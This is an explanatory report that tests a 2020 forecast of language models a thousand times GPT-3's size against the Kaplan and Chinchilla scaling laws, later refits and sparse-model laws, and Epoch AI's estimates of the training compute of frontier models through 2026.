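# Scaling language models a thousandfold beyond GPT-3, and the bandwidth limits past that point

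## The claim, and the quantities needed to test it

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. To write, it picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Developers train the model with an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions on a very large amount of text. The model's quality depends heavily on how many parameters it has, how much text it learns from and how much arithmetic is used in training. Scaling means increasing these quantities.

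In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. According to Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), it was 117 times the size of GPT-2 and more than ten times the size of any earlier neural network. Branwen had thought that the gains from scaling were already fading, and that it might be hard to justify going beyond 100 billion parameters. GPT-3's results showed no sign of fading gains. The model could also translate, unscramble anagrams and do some arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text. Branwen concluded that models with trillions of parameters were both possible and worth building.

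### The forecast of August 2020

That August, users of the discussion site LessWrong posted their probability distributions for the arrival of human-level AI. The organisers' summary, *Reflections on AI timelines forecasting thread*, counts 14 forecasters and notes that the question was loose enough for people to answer different versions of it. One forecaster, the machine-learning researcher Ethan Perez, gave a 25% chance that developers would reach human-level AI by enlarging and combining existing methods. In that scenario, the first step was a model with human-level command of language, which he expected developers to build within 1.5 to 4.5 years by adding parameters. He wrote that a model 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 was "pretty feasible". Beyond that size, he expected difficult constraints from hardware and from communication bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between the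 parts of a computer.

The claim is one line in a long forecast, and Perez gave no calculation for it. Another user objected that there was far more room to scale, partly because new kinds of memory could loosen the constraint. Perez replied that he was mostly deferring on the limits to conversations with Tim Dettmers, who researches hardware and sparse networks. Perez revised his forecast after comments from others, raising the chance of no human-level AI by 2100 from 5% to 15%, but he did not change the thousandfold figure.

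Dettmers had posted in the same thread and was more pessimistic. He thought two more orders of magnitude (a factor of 100) realistic, plus one or two from neural networks that spread better over many chips. His reasons were mostly physical. Transistors cannot shrink below the size of atoms, a chip can shed only so much heat per unit of area, signals cannot travel faster than light, and the speed of on-chip memory does not keep pace with its size. Networking also limits the size of a cluster, because past some number of machines, each new one adds more communication time than it saves in computation. With the networks of the time, he wrote, doubling the number of chips sometimes doubled the training time. His factors multiply to between 1,000 and 10,000, near Perez's limit, but he was estimating capability and processing power in general, while Perez was estimating the number of parameters.

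### What training does

A model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, which analyzes how GPT-3's test scores relate to its prediction error, gives a ratio of about 1.4 tokens per word and reports that each model in the GPT-3 family was trained on 300 billion tokens. That is a little over 200 billion words.

Training proceeds in steps. In each one the computer takes a batch of text, say a million tokens, and runs it forward through the model to get a probability for every next token. It then compares those probabilities with the tokens that really do come next and computes the loss:

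L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token i | the tokens before it)

where n is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the correct one. If the model always gives the correct token a probability of one half, L is about 0.69; at one tenth it is about 2.3, and a perfect and perfectly confident predictor would reach zero. Real text is partly unpredictable, so no model gets there.

After the forward pass, the computer works through the same calculation in reverse, which is called the backward pass. This gives each parameter's gradient, which is how strongly and in which direction a small change in that parameter would move the loss. The computer then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, which completes the step. Each step needs the parameters from the previous one, so the steps must run one after another, however many chips are used. With a million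 tokens per step, training on 300 billion tokens takes 300,000 steps. A bigger batch reduces the number of steps, but beyond a certain size it makes less efficient use of the text.

GPT-3 is a dense model, meaning every token passes through all 175 billion parameters. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token through only a few of them. Its sparsity factor is the ratio of the total parameters it stores to the active parameters each token uses. A model with 175 trillion total parameters and 1.75 trillion active parameters has a sparsity factor of 100. It needs a thousand times as much storage as GPT-3, but only ten times as much arithmetic per token.

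### Counting the arithmetic

One addition or multiplication of ordinary (floating-point) numbers is a FLOP, and a run's training compute is the total of them. A simple rule estimates it:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP, because it computes gradients for both the parameters and the intermediate results passed between layers.

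For GPT-3 the rule gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Branwen reports 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for 86,400 seconds, so this comes to 3.14 × 10^23. The rule is only approximate, and OpenAI probably reached its figure by counting theoretical operations in much the same way, so the close match is weak confirmation. The total covers only useful arithmetic. Chips spend part of their time waiting, so the hardware a run needs also depends on its utilization, the share of peak speed it achieves. At a utilization of one third, a run needs three times as many chips as the FLOP count alone would suggest, or the same number of chips for three times as long.

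### A thousand times what?

Perez said explicitly that by size he meant parameter count. He listed mixture-of-experts models and similar techniques separately, as a further factor of 100 in "effective" parameters. On the most literal reading, his thousandfold model is therefore dense, with 175 trillion parameters that are all active. Other people at the time used the phrase to mean compute or money, often loosely. In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (July 2020), Andy Jones summed up a thousandfold larger GPT-3 as one zettaFLOP/s-day (10^21 operations a second for a day). That is about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, a little over a quarter of 1,000 times GPT-3's training compute.

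| Reading of "1,000 times" | GPT-3 | A thousandfold | What it mainly demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Chips, power and time |
| Total parameters | 175 billion | 175 trillion | Memory to store them |
| Active parameters | 175 billion | 175 trillion | Memory, plus arithmetic and communication for every token |

If the training text stayed at 300 billion tokens, a dense model with 175 trillion parameters would need about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the first and third readings would coincide. But that would be too little text for a model of that size. Jones adopted the rule from 2020 scaling research that the number of training tokens should rise with the square root of compute. By the formula above, compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so under that rule parameters also rise with the square root of compute. A thousandfold increase in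 compute then gives about 32 times the tokens (roughly 10 trillion) and 32 times the parameters (about 5.5 trillion). A thousandfold increase in dense parameters requires a thousand times the tokens and a million times the compute, about 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

The exact split depends on which fitted rule one trusts. But under any rule that gives a larger model more text, the two readings differ widely, and a developer could pass 3 × 10^26 FLOP with a model that has far fewer than 175 trillion parameters. Whether Perez's forecast succeeds therefore depends a good deal on whether one checks compute or parameter count.

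### Why moving data can be the limit

A chip can compute only on numbers that have reached it. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of 2020, can do roughly 300 trillion operations a second and read 1.6 trillion bytes a second from its main memory, so it must do almost 190 operations per byte read to run at full speed. Engineers call the ratio of operations to bytes the arithmetic intensity of a calculation. If the chip loads a two-byte parameter and uses it for a single token, it does one multiplication and one addition, or one operation per byte, and sits idle more than 99% of the time. If it uses the parameter for 200 tokens each time it loads it, reading parameters no longer limits its speed. Large models need this reuse to run fast, but it gets harder to arrange as they grow. A model with 175 trillion parameters, a thousand times as many as GPT-3, would take up 350 terabytes at two bytes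 each, while the 2020 A100 held 40 gigabytes. Storing the parameters alone would take nearly 9,000 chips, and any result one chip needs from another would have to cross a link slower than either chip's own memory.

### The other things that could stop a larger run

Bandwidth was only one possible obstacle. Jones, writing a month before Perez, went through everything he could think of that might block a run 100 to 1,000 times GPT-3's size within months. He was arguing that the world was in an "overhang", in which people could already build far more powerful systems and had only to decide to do so. That gave him reason to look for obstacles and to find them small. The obstacles he listed can be restated as questions whose answers we can now look up.

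- Will anyone pay? Jones thought a billion-dollar project entirely plausible for companies the size of Google or Microsoft. He also considered whether competition would drive the profit from such models towards zero, since nothing like a drug patent protects them, and doubted that this would matter while there was so much human work to replace.
- Do the scaling laws hold? These are the fitted formulas that relate loss to parameters, tokens and compute. Jones read *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, as expecting them to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times what GPT-3 had used. Taken at face value, that would have sunk the whole idea. He suspected that he was misunderstanding something, or that the breakdown came from experiments on short passages of 1,024 tokens.
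- Can the model read long passages? GPT-3 handled 2,048 tokens at a time, and with the standard design the cost grows with the square of the length. Jones saw plenty of plausible fixes, though perhaps not ones that would be ready in months.
- Is there enough text? He put the need at 10 trillion tokens for a thousandfold run and noted that the world's 130 million or so books hold more than 10 trillion words by themselves. He would have been surprised if data were the limit.
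- Are there enough chips? GPT-3 took about 500 chip-years on Nvidia's V100, the A100's predecessor, which he reckoned at 1% of one quarter of Nvidia's sales to data centres. Several companies each wanting a hundred times as much could use up the supply, and new production would take longer than months.
- Is the finished model too expensive to use? Scaling up GPT-3's running cost by 1,000 gave him about $2 per page of output, which he still thought very cheap next to a human writer.

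Jones was least sure about bandwidth. Connecting 500,000 chips is a different problem from connecting 500, and he wrote that he did not know enough about distributed training to tell whether this was "a very sensible constraint or a very dumb one". He guessed that it could be serious, that people could probably design algorithms around it, and that proving those algorithms might take longer than months. So in the summer of 2020 the case for a bandwidth limit rested on Dettmers's physical argument, which Perez had adopted second-hand, and on an open question from Jones. Neither included a figure for how many bytes a thousandfold run would have to move, or how fast.

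## What scaling-law experiments say a thousandfold increase should buy

Researchers use scaling laws to predict the results of training runs that nobody has done yet. They train small models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record the loss each one reaches, and fit a formula that they can extend to larger runs. Applied to Perez's forecast, the formula gives the loss that a run with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute should reach, and the compute that a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's parameters would need to make good use of them.

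### The laws of 2020

The scaling laws available to forecasters in August 2020 came mostly from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-3 and nearly all large language models since, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. The training text, about 23 billion tokens, came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Most models were trained on passages of 1,024 tokens for 250,000 steps. They processed 131 billion tokens in total, or the whole collection between five and six times.

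The loss followed power laws. Each time the researchers multiplied an input by the same factor, the loss fell by the same percentage. With plenty of text, the loss was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters. With a large enough model, it was proportional to D^−0.095, where D is the number of training tokens. With compute C divided in the best way between the two, it was proportional to C^−0.050. Doubling the parameters therefore lowers the loss by only 5%, and a thousandfold rise in compute lowers it by only 29%. These trends held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. Changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly.

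The paper also recommended that parameters grow as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute. A thousandfold rise in compute would then call for a model 155 times larger, trained on only 6.5 times as many tokens. Starting from GPT-3, that is 27 trillion parameters and about 2 trillion tokens. If most new compute goes into size, parameter count is a natural measure of progress, and Perez was not alone in using it in 2020.

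Kaplan and colleagues also measured how much of a larger training run could happen in parallel. The limit is the critical batch size, past which bigger batches bring diminishing returns. It depended on the loss and not directly on the model's size, doubling with every 13% fall in loss and reaching one to two million tokens for their largest models. By their exponents, a run with 1,000 times the compute could use batches five times larger and would need only about 1.2 times as many steps, which must run one after another. They were not especially confident in the batch-size formula far outside the losses they had tested.

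### The predicted breakdown

Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of their trends bending, but they worked out that the trends must eventually break because two of their laws conflict. Under the recommended split of compute, the number of training tokens grows only as about C^0.26. By the law for text, this limits the fall in loss to about C^−0.03, because a model can learn only so much from a given amount of text. The law for compute has the loss falling faster, as C^−0.05, so with enough compute it predicts a loss lower than the available text allows.

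They put the crossing at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, and warned that the numbers could be off by a factor of ten either way. They conjectured that by this point a model would have extracted all the reliable information in the text. This is the breakdown Jones had read about, and it would occur at less than three times GPT-3's compute.

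Developers have trained well past the predicted crossing at 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP. *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading runs often use more than 10^25 FLOP, over ten times as much. The prediction failed because it relied on a mistaken rule for how much text to use. If tokens grow as the square root of compute, as later experiments found they should, the limit set by text falls as C^−0.0475. That is almost parallel to the law for compute, so the crossing moves far out of reach. Jones was therefore right to distrust the predicted breakdown in July 2020. He had wondered whether the short passages were to blame, but the fault lay in the rule for text. The loss must still level off somewhere above zero, as expected.

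### The correction of 2022

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best use of a compute budget in three ways. They trained each of a range of model sizes for four different lengths and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. They also fixed nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and spent each one on models of many sizes. Under a fixed budget a small model gets a lot of text and a large one gets little, so the loss traces a valley as size increases, and the bottom of the valley marks the best size. These are the isoFLOP experiments, and most later work borrows the method. Finally, they fitted one formula to all the results:

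L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The term with N is the penalty for a model of finite size, and the term with D is the penalty for finite text.

The best number of parameters grew with training compute C as C^0.50 when estimated from the training curves, C^0.49 from the isoFLOP valleys and C^0.46 from the formula. Kaplan and colleagues had found C^0.73. In practice, the number of training tokens should be doubled along with the number of parameters, at about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter. By the new estimate, a model with 175 billion parameters needed 4.2 trillion tokens and 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 14 times as many of each as GPT-3 used.

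To test this, the group trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had the lower loss on every part of a standard text collection and did better on nearly all the benchmarks. The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also had a slightly better optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters), and with four times as much text it was more likely to have seen some of the test passages. The group also ran a smaller test that avoids some of these problems. For 10^21 FLOP, the 2020 rule gives a best size of about 4.7 billion parameters and the new rule gives about 2.9 billion. The group trained models close to both sizes, and the smaller one performed better.

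Hoffmann and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Kaplan's group partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters and which developers lower towards the end of a run. Kaplan's group planned nearly all its runs for the same length and read off losses along the way, when the learning rate was still high. Runs planned to stop at those points would have done better. The results therefore overstated the value of text at small budgets and how fast the best model size grows with the budget.

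Model size was another problem. Many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and Kaplan's group left the embeddings, the table that turns each token into numbers, out of its parameter counts. This omission is trivial in a large model, but one of their small networks, two layers deep and 128 numbers wide, has about 390,000 parameters without the table and 6.4 million in it. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the disagreement to this way of counting and the small scale of the experiments.

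*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 minimizes training loss for a fixed training budget and does not optimize anything else. A developer who expects to run the model billions of times may prefer to train a smaller model on far more text, because a smaller model costs less to run.

### Mistakes in the fit

Two years later, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, tried to reproduce the formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a chart, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. They got 245 runs, set aside five outliers and refitted the formula:

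L = 1.817 + 482.0 / N^0.348 + 2085.4 / D^0.366

The refit matches the recovered data much better than the published version, and Besiroglu and colleagues found two reasons. The published paper rounds the exponent on D from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the penalty for finite text by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The original fitting procedure also stopped too early, as one of the lead authors confirmed. Stopping early explains the paper's unusually narrow error bars, which would have required about 600,000 training runs.

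The refit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, the same ratio the 2022 group had used for Chinchilla, so the practical advice still holds. The group's original formula had implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested another possible weakness, ambiguity in the parameter counts of the Chinchilla data. It deliberately perturbed those counts and found that the key results held up. However, the predicted loss, which measures what a thousandfold run would gain, can change even when the ratio does not.

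### Worked example: 1,000 times GPT-3's compute

GPT-3 has N = 1.75 × 10^11 parameters and was trained on D = 3 × 10^11 tokens. For these values, the published formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251, or 2.00, of which 1.69 is unavoidable. About four fifths of the avoidable loss comes from too little training text, and the rest from the model's limited size.

The larger run uses 3.15 × 10^26 FLOP. Since C = 6 × N × D, the product of N and D is 5.25 × 10^25, which at 20 tokens per parameter means 1.6 trillion parameters and 32 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.029 + 0.068, or 1.79. This model is only nine times the size of GPT-3 but is trained on 108 times as much text. The forecasts later in this report cover whether that much good text exists.

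| Constants | Floor | GPT-3 as built | GPT-3's compute at 20 tokens per parameter | 1,000 times the compute at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 1.69 | 2.00 | 1.96 | 1.79 |
| 2022, before rounding | 1.69 | 1.98 | 1.94 | 1.78 |
| Refit of 2024 | 1.82 | 2.01 | 1.99 | 1.87 |

These are the losses that a model of GPT-3's size would reach in DeepMind's setup. They are not measurements of GPT-3 itself, which was trained on different text with a different tokenizer.

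The three versions' predicted losses for GPT-3 agree to within about 0.03. After the thousandfold increase they differ by up to 0.09, mostly because their estimates of the floor differ. The floor is hard to measure from small runs because their losses are all well above it. The thousandfold increase lowers the predicted loss by 0.22 (11%) with the published constants and by 0.14 (7%) with the refit. The 2020 law predicted a 29% reduction.

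At a loss of 2.00, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives to the correct next token is 13.5%. At 1.79 it is 16.8%, and at the floor of 1.69 it would be 18.5%. The run would close more than two thirds of the gap between GPT-3 and the best possible predictor. Under the refit, which has a higher floor, the share is closer to three quarters. The size of the practical gain depends on how a lower loss affects a model's abilities, which the formula does not cover.

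### Sparse models

The scaling laws discussed so far apply to models that use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its scaling law needs another variable. In 2022 Clark and colleagues found that the benefit of adding experts shrank as models grew. Hoffmann and colleagues cited this finding but noted that it came from runs with a fixed number of tokens. Ludziejewski and colleagues later attributed the shrinking benefit partly to that fixed token count and found that mixture-of-experts models could beat dense ones at any compute budget.

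Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple (2025) varied model size and sparsity together in *Parameters vs FLOPs*. They define sparsity S as the share of experts that a token does not use, so S = 0.98 corresponds to a sparsity factor of roughly 50. For each compute budget, they fitted loss as a function of model size and sparsity, and sparser models reached a lower loss on every budget. The best sparse model had more total parameters than the best dense one but fewer active ones. With fewer active parameters, each token takes less compute, so the same budget covers more text, and the larger total gives the model more capacity to fit that text.

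Their extended formula adds two terms to the one from 2022:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + d/((1−S)^δ × N^γ) + e

Here N is the total number of parameters, and 1−S is roughly the share that is active. The fitted λ is negative, so the third term shrinks as the model becomes sparser. The fit excludes all runs with S = 0.98, which were used to check its predictions.

When total parameters were held fixed, as they would be for a developer short of memory, there was a best level of sparsity, and going past it hurt performance. The paper's main analysis has this level falling as compute rises, but its closing summary has it rising. The main analysis seems more likely to be right, since a model of fixed size can use more of its parameters on each token when it has more compute. On reading comprehension, sparse models also did worse than dense models with the same loss.

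Abnar and colleagues note that they counted only arithmetic and left out memory and communication overhead, which could grow with sparsity. This is their most important caveat for a question about bandwidth. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fitted nearly the same formula to a new set of runs and found the same pattern at five budgets: as sparsity rises, total parameters increase, active parameters decrease and loss falls. As the title indicates, the best model by a count of arithmetic need not be the best one for a real cluster.

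### Newer formulas for dense models

The 2022 formula has separate penalty terms for model size and the amount of training text. Li and colleagues suspected that the two interact, and tested this by training roughly 1,000 dense models, using about 3 million Nvidia H100 hours. They trained each model size on a series of token counts, each √2 times the one before, and subtracted the losses at neighbouring counts. This cancels everything in the loss that depends on size alone. For each size, the differences followed a clean power law in the number of tokens, but the exponent varied with size, whereas the 2022 formula uses the same exponent for every size.

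Their replacement, called Farseer, lets the exponent vary:

L = exp(a₃N^γ + b₃) + exp(a₂N^β + b₂) × D^(−exp(a₁N^α + b₁))

Farseer has nine constants to fit and the 2022 formula has five, so Farseer should match the data it was fitted to more closely. Models left out of the fit are a better test. On a set of these, including one with 25.1 billion parameters, Farseer's average error was 0.50%, against 2.68% for the 2022 formula. On a loss of about 1.8, an error of 2.68% is about 0.05, which is between a fifth and a third of the gain in the worked example above.

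Farseer also changes the recommended ratio of training tokens to parameters. Li and colleagues find that 20 tokens per parameter is about right for budgets of 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP but too low for larger ones, and that the best ratio rises steadily with budget. Hoffmann and colleagues had seen a hint of this in their data, where the best model size grew more slowly at high budgets, and they warned that they might be overestimating the best size for large models. Li and colleagues add that recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 use higher ratios, but this is limited support because developers also raise the ratio to make models cheaper to run.

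A third formula, in *Skaling* (2026), combines the exponents of the 2022 law with an interaction between model size and training text like the one in the 2020 law. On the Farseer runs, its error for models larger than those in the fit was about a third of the 2022 formula's (0.47 against 1.48), but on the most distant points the two were nearly equal (2.32 against 2.46). When the fit used only an L-shaped subset of the runs, the new formula's error on those distant points was much lower (1.57 against 9.82).

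It would be rash to rely on any one of these. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 scaling-law papers and showed, using both existing and newly trained models, that ordinary choices of setup and curve fitting can change the conclusions. Its researchers know of no procedure that guarantees a good fit. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the difficulty as a Rashomon effect, the statistical term for many different models explaining the same data about equally well. It cites Czech and colleagues (2026), who report systematic biases in the curves that researchers fit to isoFLOP valleys, the method that had seemed the most direct.

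### Worked example: 175 trillion parameters

Perez measured scale in parameters, and the choice of scaling rule matters much more for that measure. The compute needed to train a model with 175 trillion parameters depends on how much text it should be trained on and how many of its parameters are used for each token.

| Rule | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute | Multiple of GPT-3's |
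|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's token count, dense | 300 billion | 0.002 | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 1,000 |
| Exponent of 2020 (N grows as C^0.73), dense | 4 trillion | 0.02 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 13,000 |
| Sparsity factor of 30 | 1,400 trillion | 240 | 5 × 10^28 FLOP | 160,000 |
| Ratio of 2022, dense | 3,500 trillion | 20 | 4 × 10^30 FLOP | 12 million |

Training a 175-trillion-parameter model on the same 300 billion tokens as GPT-3 would take 6 × (1.75 × 10^14) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^26 floating-point operations, the thousandfold figure from the previous section. Training it on more text would take more compute, but every scaling law published since 2020 implies that using so little text wastes parameters.

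Under the 2020 exponent, parameter count N grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, so a thousandfold increase in N takes about 12,900 times the compute (1,000^(1/0.73)). Applying that multiple to GPT-3 assumes that its size was well matched to its compute. Starting instead from the constant that Kaplan and colleagues fitted lowers the estimate to about 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

With a sparsity factor of 30, 5.8 trillion parameters are active for each token, and at 240 tokens per active parameter the training run processes 1.4 × 10^15 tokens. The 240 is a working assumption, 12 times the dense ratio. Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models need more text per active parameter, but none of the formulas above gives the exact number. At 20 tokens per active parameter, the same model would need only 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Assuming 240, a thousand times GPT-3's training compute would be enough for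 a model with about 14 trillion total parameters, 80 times as many as GPT-3.

The dense model, the one Perez literally describes, needs by far the most compute, though the estimate depends heavily on the fit. Solving for the best amount of text, instead of assuming 20 tokens per parameter, gives about 2 × 10^30 FLOP with the 2024 refit and about 5 × 10^31 with the unrounded constants of 2022. The refit puts the model's loss at 1.83, against 1.87 for the thousandfold-compute run, so the last 0.04 would take almost 12,000 times as much compute. If the laws are anywhere near right, a developer with a thousand times GPT-3's compute has little reason to build a dense model of that size, even if the hardware allows it.

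All of this is far outside the range of the experiments. The largest isoFLOP budget in 2022 was 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The thousandfold-compute run is about 100,000 times larger than that, and 550 times larger than Chinchilla, the one big run that tested the law. The dense model uses over a billion times the largest isoFLOP budget and has 11,000 times as many parameters as the largest model in those experiments. Abnar and colleagues illustrate their sparsity results at 10^20 FLOP, 500 million times less than the sparse run in the table. *Ambiguous Fits* cites a paper on scaling laws that, according to its title, extrapolate 300 times past the fit.

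## How large training runs and models have become since GPT-3

OpenAI published both GPT-3's parameter count and its training compute. Since GPT-4, the companies that train the largest models have mostly published neither, so the record since 2020 relies partly on outside estimates. Most of the compute figures below come from Epoch AI, whose researchers refitted the Chinchilla formula. Multiples are relative to GPT-3's training compute, taken as 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP.

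| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 | Total parameters (active) | Basis of the compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1 | 175 billion (all) | Disclosed |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | Dec 2021 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 2 | 280 billion (all) | Published details |
| PaLM (Google) | Apr 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8 | 540 billion (all) | Published details |
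| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Mar 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 67 | Unpublished | Estimate |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | Dec 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 160 | Unpublished | Estimate |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Jul 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 120 | 405 billion (all) | Published details |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | Feb 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 1,100 | Unpublished | Estimate |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Feb 2025 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 670 | Unpublished | Estimate |
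| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 480 | Unpublished | Speculative estimate |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Jul 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1,600 | Unpublished | Estimate |
| Largest models of 2026 | 2026 | About 10^27 | About 3,000 | Unpublished | Informal guess |

GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it believed were above that level. Newer models are not always larger. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 but was smaller, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* At the time, the labs were putting much of their effort into better algorithms.

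### How Epoch AI estimates undisclosed compute

If a developer publishes a model's architecture and the amount of training text, its training compute is easy to estimate. Epoch AI uses the formula 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP correspond to about 16 trillion training tokens. Epoch explains in *Estimation* that it prefers this method because estimates from hardware usually involve a guess about utilization.

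Those estimates use a different product:

training compute ≈ number of chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Epoch's worked example is iGPT-L, an image model that OpenAI trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days. A V100 can do 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and Epoch assumes that the run achieved 30% of that. The result is 2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Large runs typically achieve 30% to 50%, so a wrong guess about utilization alone should not change the estimate by much more than a factor of 1.5. Not knowing how many chips a developer used, or for how long, causes much larger errors. For GPT-4, Epoch had only second-hand reports from which to estimate the training time.

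When there is no usable information about the hardware either, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. It collects models with known compute and, for each standard test, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then reads off the compute at which each curve matches the undisclosed model's score, and takes the median over all the tests. To check the method, Epoch AI removed known models from the data and estimated their compute the same way. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2 was close (3.4 × 10^24 against a true 3.0 × 10^24), but the one for DeepSeek-v2 was 4.6 times too high.

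The DeepSeek error probably comes from the method's main weakness. It infers heavy compute from a high score, so it overestimates the training compute of any developer who has found a more efficient way to train. Epoch tries to limit this by fitting only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It does not use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores also depend on the compute they use to produce each answer.

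Epoch grades its confidence in each record. The true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate for the best grade, 10 for the middle grade and 31 for the worst, each with 90% confidence. Epoch's documentation uses GPT-4 as an example of the worst grade, although its mid-2025 list of large models puts GPT-4 in a middle category. Epoch's revisions also give a sense of how large the errors can be. In mid-2025 it estimated GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and by September its estimate had more than tripled. Over the same months it lowered its estimate for Grok 3 from 4.6 × 10^26 to 3.5 × 10^26.

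### When a run first passed 1,000 times GPT-3's compute

A thousand times GPT-3's training compute is 3.14 × 10^26 FLOP. The first model with a central estimate above that is xAI's Grok 3, released on 17 February 2025. It was also the first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data, according to Epoch's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

Estimates differ on whether Grok 3 passed the thousandfold mark, and by how much. Epoch's newer figure is only 11% above it. In *Compute-intensive models*, a table of large runs, the older, higher figure is based on the training time of a cluster of 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023 and 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, Musk wrote that Grok 3 had taken ten times the compute of Grok 2 in pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. Epoch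 puts Grok 2 at 3.0 × 10^25 operations, so his statement would put Grok 3 at about 3.0 × 10^26, slightly below the mark.

A calculation from the size of the cluster gives a similar figure. An H100 can do about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so 100,000 of them running for 90 days at 40% utilization would do 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The total would be 2.3 × 10^26 at 30% utilization and 3.9 × 10^26 at 50%. If there is a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 3 of Epoch's estimate, and errors in either direction are equally likely, the chance that Grok 3 passed the mark is about 56% on the newer estimate and 72% on the older one.

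Grok 4, released that July, has a larger estimated margin at 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP, but the true margin may be smaller. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, and warns that this figure and the FLOP count rest largely on public statements from xAI that are "often vague". Running at full speed for that time, the chips would have done 8.9 × 10^26 16-bit operations, so the published estimate implies 56% utilization, a little above the usual range. At 40%, the same chip-hours would give 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the same as Grok 3.

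February 2025 is still the best date for when training runs crossed the thousandfold mark, four years and nine months after GPT-3. GPT-4.5 came out ten days after Grok 3, and it also passed the mark if its estimate is too low by half. Both models must have finished training somewhat before their release. If all of these estimates are too high, the crossing may have come later in 2025 or in 2026.

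Estimates for newer models are scarcer. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in a summary from July 2026 or later. According to a guess in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum comment, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, are the right size for training with 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute. That is 2 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes a thousand times GPT-3's compute.

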